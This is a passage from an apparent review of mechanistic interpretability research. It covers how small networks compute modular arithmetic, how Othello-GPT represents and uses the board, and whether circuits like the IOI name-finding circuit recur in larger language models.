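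In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that the clock formula explains 95% of the variance in their network's logits. The formula can fit the logits of a network that uses the pizza algorithm even better, which weakens this result as evidence for the clock algorithm. The fit still supports the claim that the network uses waves at a few frequencies, but deciding between the two algorithms requires evidence about how the network combines *a* and *b*.

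### From addition to other groups

Mathematicians treat addition modulo 113 as one example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another group, called S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one general algorithm for all finite groups:

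1. Turn the elements *a* and *b* into matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix for the combined element.
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply by the matrix for the inverse of *c* and add up the diagonal. The total is largest when *c* is correct.

For addition, the matrices are rotations and the diagonal adds up to 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is the clock algorithm's score. S₅ has several possible sets of matrices, and the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used two of them. Scores based on these two explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and removing the rest left the loss unchanged. Different networks learned different sets, just as addition networks learn different frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general principle is universal but the details of each network are somewhat arbitrary.

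Stander and colleagues later disputed this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Stander study examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found circuits that sort elements into cosets instead of multiplying matrices. Cosets are equal-sized classes that divide up a group. For example, the numbers modulo 6 split into {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. If the coset account is right, explaining 84.8% of the variance and passing an ablation test weren't enough to identify the algorithm, just as a good fit to the clock formula didn't rule out the pizza algorithm.

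McCracken and colleagues propose that cosets can unify all of these accounts. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

This doesn't work directly for 113 because it is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that produce similar responses in a neuron. At frequency 14, for example, numbers that differ by 8 produce almost the same response, so 20, 28 and 36 would belong to the same approximate coset. A neuron is active when the answer is in its approximate coset, and neurons at other frequencies rule out the remaining candidates. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus,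 which fits the handful found in practice.

The evidence covers networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and many moduli. McCracken and colleagues could describe the input to nearly every first-layer neuron with simple waves. Across a wide range of training settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated formulas. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

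On this view, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. That seems to describe fairly what they share, but it doesn't replace the more detailed accounts. Only the pizza account predicts that a network restricted to one circle will fail on numbers opposite each other. Predicting the effect of changing a network's attention also requires knowing which implementation the network uses.

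McCracken and colleagues list several open questions. A one-layer network without attention or a trained embedding learns every available frequency (56 for a modulus of 113). They don't know why adding a trained embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful. They also can't say how many neurons each frequency needs, and they haven't tested groups between addition, which is simple, and permutations, which are much more complex.

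### Multiplication in the wrong coordinates

Transformers can also grok multiplication modulo a prime, but in earlier studies the solution seemed to use every frequency, which suggested an algorithm with no simple description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that those studies put the numbers in the wrong order.

Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
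|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents. The result is 3⁵, which equals 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition. A pattern that repeats regularly when the numbers are ordered by exponent looks irregular when they are in their usual order.

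Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, using the same design and training settings as Nanda and colleagues. With the numbers in their usual order, no frequency stood out in the embedding, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out and 496 neurons passed the 85% threshold. The mathematics of the task determines this ordering, so the result is unlikely to come from trying many orderings until one looked tidy. Similarly sparse patterns appeared in follow-up runs for ten primes, and in about 80% of the random seeds tested for 113.

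The finding is still less well supported than the one for addition. It comes from a short, single-author workshop paper that reports no ablations, so the evidence shows that the waves are present but not that the network depends on them. The paper also says that the MLP applies the angle-addition identities but doesn't explain how the neurons do so.

The work on multiplication also shows that the success with addition depended heavily on a good choice of coordinates. The usual Fourier transform happens to suit addition modulo 113. Researchers who knew less about the task might have concluded that the same weights had no simple structure.

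### How much "fully" covers

None of these revisions shows that Nanda and colleagues were wrong about their network's broad method. Their measurements still stand, and the pizza algorithm and most of the other alternatives come from networks with different designs or tasks. If "fully reverse engineer" means identifying the waves the network uses and how they single out the correct answer, their claim is close to true. In 2026, Nguyen still describes the addition algorithm as fully reverse-engineered.

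The claim is too strong if it also covers how the network computes the sum. The 2023 account describes what the MLP produces but not how its neurons produce it, and running all 12,769 inputs couldn't reveal that omission. A table listing the answer to every problem would pass the same check without explaining anything about the network. Testing every input, which the IOI studies couldn't do, determines whether an account gets the outputs right but not how much of the mechanism it describes.

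The missing part was hard to supply even though the network has one layer, makes no mistakes, and performs a task whose mathematics was already well understood. The integration account came almost two years later, for a version with simpler attention, and its guarantees are still loose. Researchers who study arithmetic in language models have far more neurons to explain and can't run every possible input.

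## Othello-GPT: evidence for a board representation and the missing account of how it is computed

Researchers have unusually good evidence about what Othello-GPT represents, but they know less about how it computes than they do for modular addition, where they know the algorithm but only part of how the neurons carry it out. Othello-GPT's training data consists only of lists of moves, with no board positions.

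### Learning legal moves from lists of squares

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of the squares played doesn't directly show who owns each one.

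Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million computer-generated games in which every move was a random legal one. The network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time in the championship version and 0.01% of the time in the random-game version, compared with 93.29% before training.

Memorised games can't explain this. In a further test, the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data. The resulting network had never seen a sequence starting with C5, but it still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. (Some positions from those games can also arise after other openings, so the positions weren't all new.)

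### What the 2022 probes and edits found

Li and colleagues used two kinds of probe to predict from the model's activations whether each square is empty, black or white. The linear probe multiplies the activations by a matrix and picks the class with the highest score. The nonlinear probe adds a layer of ReLU neurons between the activations and the scores. The table shows each probe's lowest error rate across the layers.

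| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control for the possibility that a nonlinear probe might work out the board by itself from the list of moves. If the probe could do this, it should also succeed on the untrained network, but there it does hardly better than the linear probe. Training must therefore have made the board much easier to recover. Even on the untrained network, probes do better than always answering "empty", which would be wrong about 47% of the time, because random weights preserve some information about which squares have been played.

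Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They took a position, chose one square, and changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour there. The edit repeatedly applies

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activation vector, α is the step size, and L is the probe's loss if the edited board is treated as the right answer. Unlike ordinary patching, this method can create a board that no legal game could produce.

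The researchers edited the activations after five successive layers, at the last move only. A single edit isn't enough, since later layers can still draw on information about the original board. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its old colour, and the new colour lasted only after further edits.

If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's N highest-ranked moves should match them. The researchers counted each illegal move in this list, and each legal move missing from it, as an error. Across 1,000 positions that could occur in play, the network made 0.12 errors on average with edited activations, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For 1,000 impossible positions, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

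These results are hard to explain if the board representation is a by-product that the network doesn't use. The network's predictions follow the edited board even when nothing like that board could have appeared in training. Edits also show which squares matter for a particular move. For the network trained on random games, these are almost exactly the discs that make the move legal. The network trained on championship games also depends on many other squares, which makes sense because whether a move is good depends on more of the board than whether it is legal.

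### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded from the poor accuracy of linear probes that the board representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that those probes had used the wrong categories. The network mainly encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reads the board with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe for black, white and empty.

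The difference comes from the alternating turns. Let *m* be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *s* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then

colour = *m* × *s*

A linear probe can add quantities but can't multiply them. "Mine" means black on about half of all turns and white on the other half, so a direction for "mine" gives the probe almost no information about colour on average. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying the value for "mine" by a value for whose turn it is.

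This also roughly predicts the linear colour probe's poor accuracy. On average, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that classified all of these correctly and assigned colours to the occupied squares at random would be right about 76% of the time (0.53 + 0.47/2), close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues report.

The 2022 measurements were therefore sound, but they didn't support the conclusion about linearity. A failed linear probe shows that one particular property isn't linearly readable, but a closely related property may still have a linear code. The nonlinear probe's success was also slightly misleading, because the probe was performing a step that the network may never perform. Similarly, the weights of the modular multiplication network looked disordered until someone reordered the numbers.

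Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of projecting our preconceptions onto a model. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so a network that represents discs as the current player's or the opponent's needs to learn the rule only once, even though black and white seem natural to a person watching a game.

The new labels also make the edits much simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues add a fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer:

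x′ = x + α d

where d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square. They also tried removing discs, which Li and colleagues hadn't. The table shows the average number of errors per position.

| Change to the board | No edit | Edit with nonlinear probe | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

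Other researchers have reproduced the main findings. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports near-perfect edits with linear directions. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) checked for a second linear copy of the board by deleting the probe's directions late in the network and training a new probe on what remained. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three classes.

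### A readable board that edits can't reach

Linear probes can recover the board from a network's layers even where editing that representation doesn't change the network's predictions as expected. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of several sizes. The smallest had one layer and one attention head, and about 95% of the moves it predicted were legal. Probes recovered the board from one-layer networks with roughly 90% accuracy, but edits to the representation didn't change the predictions as expected. Edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer network also failed, although probes were 99.5% accurate there.

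Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the deeper network uses the board mainly in its middle layers, and that the one-layer network doesn't use it. The first conclusion fits the evidence well, but the second is less certain because their edit seems to come after the network's only layer. No attention head or neuron runs after that point, so the edit can't show whether the layer used board information to compute its output.

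The choice of property still limits what a probe can find. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels for each square. Some of the features seem to track whether a disc can still change colour, a property that a probe for the current board would not test for. These features varied between training runs of the autoencoder, though, and they may instead respond to simpler patterns at edges and corners.

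### From moves to board to legal moves

Neither the probes nor the edits explain how the network computes which discs change colour, or how it then computes the legal moves from the resulting board. Two networks with completely different algorithms could pass both tests if they stored the board in the same way.

Researchers understand one part of the computation fairly well: how the network computes whether a square is empty. A played square never becomes empty again, so the network only has to check whether the square appears among the moves so far. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy the earlier moves to the current position in the sequence. A probe that distinguishes empty from occupied squares is 76.8% accurate before these heads act and 98.9% accurate afterwards. The weights also support this account. When a square has been played, the heads write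 a vector that points in nearly the opposite direction to the probe's "empty" vector for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite.

Ownership is much harder to compute. A person would replay the game, changing the colours after each move. The network can't do this for long, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If updating the board took one layer per move, the network's eight layers could replay only eight moves, but a full game has about 60. So the network must process many moves in parallel, before it has worked out the boards that preceded them.

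Nanda and colleagues found two clues about how the network computes the board state. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the mine-and-yours code. The network also has a linear direction for the discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting this direction for one flipped disc makes the predictions largely match a board on which that disc hadn't flipped, with 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the edit. This shows that information about flips affects the network's predictions, but not how the network works out which discs to flip.

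The order of the steps also changes during a game. From around move 30, the correct moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, although we would expect the network to finish the board first and then find the legal moves. This becomes more common as the game goes on, and it persists if the board needs to be only 90% correct, or correct only on the squares that make the moves legal. This may be because simple shortcuts work better late in the game, when few squares are still empty and a larger share of them are legal moves.

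Edits to the board representation still work in these late positions (0.11 errors compared with 1.99), so the network still uses the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has several circuits for predicting moves, or that it makes a quick prediction in the early layers and then uses the board to refine it. In either case, "compute the board, then find the legal moves" is an incomplete description.

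### A bag of heuristics

An informal project in 2024 tried to explain how Othello-GPT computes its board representation and concluded that the model probably learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in the second layer activates if the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the opponent".

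This is a reasonable guess, because the new disc at A4 must have trapped at least one disc, and a line ending at D4 is one possibility. But the rule ignores the colours of B4 and C4, so the neuron sometimes marks discs wrongly, and later layers have to correct these errors. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the same pattern one row down would need another neuron.

The case study behind this example, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces how the network implements the rule. A neuron in the first layer detects whether B4 has been played and suppresses the second-layer neuron if it hasn't. Many similar small circuits may together produce the whole board, but this is still a hypothesis, which the case study leaves for others to verify.

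The 2024 project found more systematic evidence for the later step, from board to legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that can make a move legal. Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers detect about three-quarters of these very accurately, each responding to arrangements that allow one particular move. Removing such neurons usually makes the move less likely, by about 1.5% on average. Removing neurons of this kind from the final layer has the opposite effect, perhaps because the network was trained on random games and has to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves.

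The researchers said they couldn't rule out a more compact algorithm that operates alongside these rules. But heuristics may be close to the best a transformer of this size can do. To calculate flips exactly, a component would need to know the discs' colours before the latest move, and those depend on its own results for all the earlier moves. The network can't feed those results back into the same layer. Applying rules that are usually right and then correcting the errors avoids this problem.

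A general rule for all squares might not save much either, since the network would still have to apply it separately in every row, column and diagonal. But the network's 25 million parameters leave plenty of room for special cases, and a smaller network might have to find something more compact. Nobody has shown what the simplest workable algorithm would look like, so calling the network a "bag of heuristics" (a term researchers also use for arithmetic in language models) doesn't necessarily mean that it learned badly.

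### How many neurons the rules explain

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules with decision trees, which predict a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Here the number is how active a neuron will be. Each prediction uses at most four questions about who owns each square, which square was just played, and which discs that move flipped. A typical rule might be that a neuron becomes active when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal belongs to the opponent, and the one after that belongs to the current player.

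In layer 5, the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explain more than 70% of the variance in 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Replacing well-explained neurons with their trees' predictions kept the network's moves accurate, while ablating the same neurons did much more damage. This test resembles the one in which researchers replaced neurons with formulas in the modular-addition network, and it is better evidence than a good fit alone.

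Singh and colleagues also tested whether neurons do the specific job their trees describe. Suppose a move to H3 can become legal along a diagonal or a row. They zeroed the outputs of the neurons whose rules match the diagonal. If the rules are right, H3 should become less likely when the diagonal makes it legal, but not when only the row does. The table shows the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board.

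| Effect on the legal move | Targeted line | Control line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability (percentage points) | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The targeted effect is about ten times as large as the control for extreme drops, but only twice as large for the average drop. Including the 12 squares next to the centre weakens the contrast for extreme drops to 5.8% against 1.5%.

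The neurons clearly contribute to the moves their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of the targeted cases, the move keeps more than a tenth of its original probability after ablation, so something else must support it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their account misses other mechanisms. Self-repair could be one, since later layers can respond to the ablation in the experiment, but nobody has tested this here.

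The trees also explain little of how the network computes the board, because they take the true board as input, including which discs have just flipped. They describe only how a neuron responds to that board. The best-explained neurons are in the two layers that mainly turn the board into legal moves. In the earlier layers, where the network constructs the board, the computation seems more spread out, and fewer neurons follow simple rules.

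Even for legality, four questions aren't always enough, because a line that traps several discs can involve more than four squares. A tree fitted to one neuron also can't capture a computation shared by a group of neurons. Singh and colleagues also point to separate work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following local rules of this kind. The bag of heuristics is therefore a well-supported explanation of part of how the network finds legal moves. It is also a plausible explanation of how the network tracks ownership, but a much less complete one.

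### Whether to call it a world model

Li and colleagues describe Othello-GPT as evidence for a world model, meaning an understandable model of the process that produces the training sequences. Researchers disagree a lot about the phrase, partly because they expect different things from a world model. Some look for an internal representation of the board. Others also require the network to behave consistently however a position was reached, and to reuse its board representation when it learns a new task.

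In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue that the original evidence extends to larger and more varied models. They trained seven families of language models on Othello, including T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with up to 7 billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Prior training on ordinary text often made the models worse at the game, especially when they were trained on less Othello data.

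Yuan and Søgaard also wanted evidence that didn't rely on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations. They looked for a linear transformation that would align two models' internal representations of the same games. For random games, the cosine similarity after alignment ranged from about 73% to 97%. In examples from two of the best models, the vectors for neighbouring squares also tended to be similar. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided.

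The alignment results don't support such a strong claim. They compare the models with each other and not with the board, and two models that stored only the list of moves might also align well. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models trained on that much data predicted an illegal move between 24% and 38% of the time. High similarity between models that make so many mistakes can't show that they represent the board correctly.

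Results are also worse for two consecutive moves, with error rates rising to between 2.8% and 6.2% even with the full random-game data. A legal second move requires no planning, though Yuan and Søgaard connect the increase to the difficulty of planning ahead. After a legal first move, the model has an ordinary game with one more move in it, so we would expect an error rate close to the original 0.1%.

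*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model tracks the board. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players fill the whole board and a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Legal moves are harder to guess in Othello, where the untrained network had a 93% error rate. But different Othello boards can still allow the same next moves and differ only in the moves they allow later.

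Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways:

- If two lists of moves lead to the same board, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- If they lead to different boards, the model should recognise the continuations that are legal after one and illegal after the other.

The researchers applied these tests to Othello, logic puzzles and taxi routes in Manhattan, and found that models that do well on the usual measures can have world models far less coherent than they appear. The taxi model almost always predicted a possible turn, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads, and its routes often failed when the researchers added detours.

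The result may not apply equally to both versions of Othello-GPT. Du and colleagues note that models in this study trained on synthetic data, such as random walks, sometimes had better world models than those trained on real data. Most of the work on Othello-GPT's neurons and board directions uses the version trained on random games, so a failure by a model trained on championship games wouldn't necessarily count against that work.

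A second study asks whether a model reuses the board on new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, train the model further on a few examples, and see how it labels the rest. They repeat this with many sets of labels and calculate two scores:

respecting the board = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

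A model that always answered 0 would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so a good result requires high scores on both. Othello models had only a weak tendency to generalise by board. They had a stronger tendency to generalise by the set of legal next moves, which suggests that they tend to treat two different boards alike if the same moves are legal on both. Models that did better on these measures also did better on new tasks that depended on the board.

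Vafa and colleagues argue that this reveals which of several readable properties the network relies on, something ordinary probes miss. Their test also doesn't depend on whether the researcher labels the discs black and white or mine and yours, because both labelings give the same answer about whether two boards are identical.

The editing experiments partly answer the objection about probes, because they show that the network uses its board representation to predict moves. A defender of the world-model claim could add that Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, so its training did not reward keeping the board available for anything else. Critics can reply that people care about world models largely because they expect them to be useful for new tasks, and that a board representation useful only for the original task does not meet that expectation.

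Both sets of results could be right. The network may use the board in its middle layers and then organise its final layers around the legal moves, which would also explain why late edits to the board have no effect. Further training would then start from a network whose output reflects the moves more than the board. Researchers could test this by training the new task on activations from a middle layer. If the network then generalised according to the board, the weak results would mainly be due to information the last layers discard. If it still generalised according to the legal moves, the case for a reusable world model would be much weaker.

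## Whether the small-model mechanisms recur in larger language models

GPT-2 small has about 117 million parameters, and the networks that learned Othello and modular addition are much smaller. Findings about them could carry over to larger language models in three ways. The same types of component could appear, as induction heads do in models of many sizes. The components could also work together in the same way, so that the whole circuit recurs. Or the larger models could have different circuits that researchers can still find with the same methods.

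Evidence that one part of a small model's mechanism recurs in a larger model is often weak evidence that the rest does. For example, a larger model could have heads that copy names but choose which name to copy by a different procedure.

### The name-finding circuit in other models

Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. As in the smaller model, only a few heads directly affected the choice between the two names. But some of these heads didn't attend to both names, which suggested they were doing something more complex than the name movers.

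In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT-2 medium more thoroughly. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in all 1,000 of their test sentences. They found all the types of head from the original circuit, working in the same three stages. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the mover heads copy the name that remains.

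The main difference is in a negative mover head, 19.1. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to the correct name and lower its logit, which hurts performance. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. Because the repeated name is the wrong answer, this helps performance, and the head has a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other head. This may be part of what Wang and colleagues had noticed.

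*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports the same reversal in Pythia. Both names already have high logits in the residual stream that reaches the copy-suppression heads, and the heads lower the logit of the name that occurs more often. So a type of component can recur and keep its basic operation (lowering the logit of a token the model already predicts) while its effect on the task changes from harmful to helpful.

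Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit in Pythia-160M and then checked whether its steps also appear in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they calculated

share = effect of ablating the named heads / effect of ablating every head that could act at that step

The heads that write the answer account for more than 70% of the effect at their step, and the share for earlier steps is generally above 50%. The models differ in some details. For instance, the larger models use duplicate-token heads, but Pythia-160M doesn't.

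This is good evidence that the circuit recurs in outline, but at some steps up to half of the effect could come from heads that the account doesn't mention. The shares also measure one step at a time. The account could score much worse when the steps are tested together, as the claims about induction heads did under causal scrubbing.

A list of important heads can go out of date during training even though the model keeps using the same procedure. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and the relative contribution of each step in the procedure stayed fairly stable.

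Larger models also tend to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of each model's performance, and found a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the number of components in the IOI circuit. They left out Pythia's 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter versions because of the computing power required. All the Pythia models share an architecture and a training set, which could explain some of the similarity between their circuits.

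Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared models with different training data. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns on IOI and three other tasks, ablated them, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads had the strongest effect on every task except IOI. Xu considers this exception consistent with heads that copy a name at the end of the sentence. That supports the last step of the circuit but provides little evidence about the earlier ones. As the title suggests, the right attention pattern also isn't enough to show that a head matters for the task.

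### A single head that breaks the task

Venkatesh (2026) argues in the preprint *Architecture, Not Scale* that some large models are easier to analyze than small ones. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another until the logit difference on the IOI task had fallen by 80%. This took two to five ablations in three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and a single ablation in each of three Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion.

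Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 28 query heads share four sets of keys and values. The comparison with Pythia is uneven because disabling one shared set affects seven heads at once.

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer. Removing all the attention heads in that layer also lowers the models' accuracy at recalling facts, such as the capital of France, by 97% and 93%. The layer seems to provide something that very different tasks need, so finding a critical head there doesn't show that this head picks the name. Similarly, GPT-2 small fails at IOI without its first MLP, but that doesn't show that the MLP contains the whole name-finding circuit.

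Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data and methods. Isolating the effect of the architecture would require training otherwise identical models with and without shared keys and values.

### Shared between two tasks, or needed for everything

If a circuit is a reusable part of a model, it should turn up in other tasks. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a task about coloured objects. The prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the pencil's colour. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

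Merullo and colleagues found that, among the 2% of heads most important to each task, 25 out of 32 (78%) were shared. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word ("pencil" here) and uses it to decide which word to copy. But in the colour task, "content gatherer" heads collect information from the question and direct the mover heads towards an answer, whereas the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit direct them away from an incorrect one.

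The S-inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and didn't help. Merullo and colleagues predicted that the model would do better if these heads worked as they do on IOI sentences. They forced three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours:

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
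|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

This isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The result for the negative mover is unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The S-inhibition result is more informative, because most of the S-inhibition heads' effect has to pass through other heads, and the movers' attention to the wrong colours did fall, by 8.7% on average. The IOI account had predicted how changing one part of the model would affect another, on a task the account didn't cover.

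The 78% overlap is harder to interpret. Two tasks could share components because they use the same algorithm, or because nearly every task needs those components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included IOI, addition, logic and school science questions. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

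They measured how specific a circuit is to its task as

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

They did this for circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs, and for circuits of single neurons. The table shows the results for EAP-IG, one of their two search methods.

| Parts of the circuit | Typical share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
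|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are therefore consistent from prompt to prompt, but removing the circuit for another task does almost as much damage as removing the right one. Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. They are much more specific, but few of the same neurons matter from one prompt to the next. (IOI is an exception, since removing its neuron circuit didn't change accuracy at all.)

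In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the beginning of the prompt, which is common when a head has no useful function to perform.

The search method also had a surprisingly large effect. The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that EAP-IG finds for different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56, but circuits that EAP-IG and the other method, RelP, find for the same task have an overlap of only 0.23. Someone comparing circuits from two papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

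These results make the 78% figure weaker evidence of a shared algorithm, but they don't refute Merullo and colleagues. Their figure counts only attention heads, while most of the components shared across tasks in the Llama model were MLPs. Merullo and colleagues also point out that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years (the "greater-than" task) shares essentially no heads with its IOI circuit. The experiment with the S-inhibition heads gives their interpretation support that overlap alone can't provide.

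### Whether the search methods carry over

Manual analysis of the kind that produced the 26-head circuit is slow, so researchers who study larger models usually rely on automated searches. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that compares these methods on several models and tasks. Let f(k) be the normalised faithfulness of a circuit that contains a fraction k of the model's connections. The benchmark scores a method by

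∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A score of 0 means the method's circuits match the model's average performance at every size. Random circuits score about 0.7. The table shows the best score for each model and task.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Addition and subtraction | – | – | – | 0.00 |
| Simple multiple choice | – | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
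| Easier science questions | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions | – | – | – | 0.18 |

On the IOI task, the best methods for finding where in a model a behaviour happens do as well with Llama as with GPT-2 small, which is almost 70 times smaller. However, the benchmark doesn't test whether Llama's circuit has name movers or S-inhibition heads, so a good score doesn't mean that the original mechanism recurs.

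The score is also more forgiving than it looks, because the integral gives equal weight to equal ranges of k and so hardly reflects the small circuits that people could hope to understand. A method would score 0.01 if its circuits recovered nothing until they included 1% of the connections, and everything from then on. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 connections. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has about 1.6 million connections counted the same way, it would be around 16,000.

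Some methods that work well on GPT-2 small also fail on a slightly larger model. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, developed a search that follows entire paths from input to output. In GPT-2 small, it recovered 97.5% of the components and 47.6% of the connections in the published IOI circuit, and its benchmark score was 0.02 (lower is better). On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 for random circuits. Qwen has 24 layers to GPT-2 small's 12, and Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too few of the additional paths.

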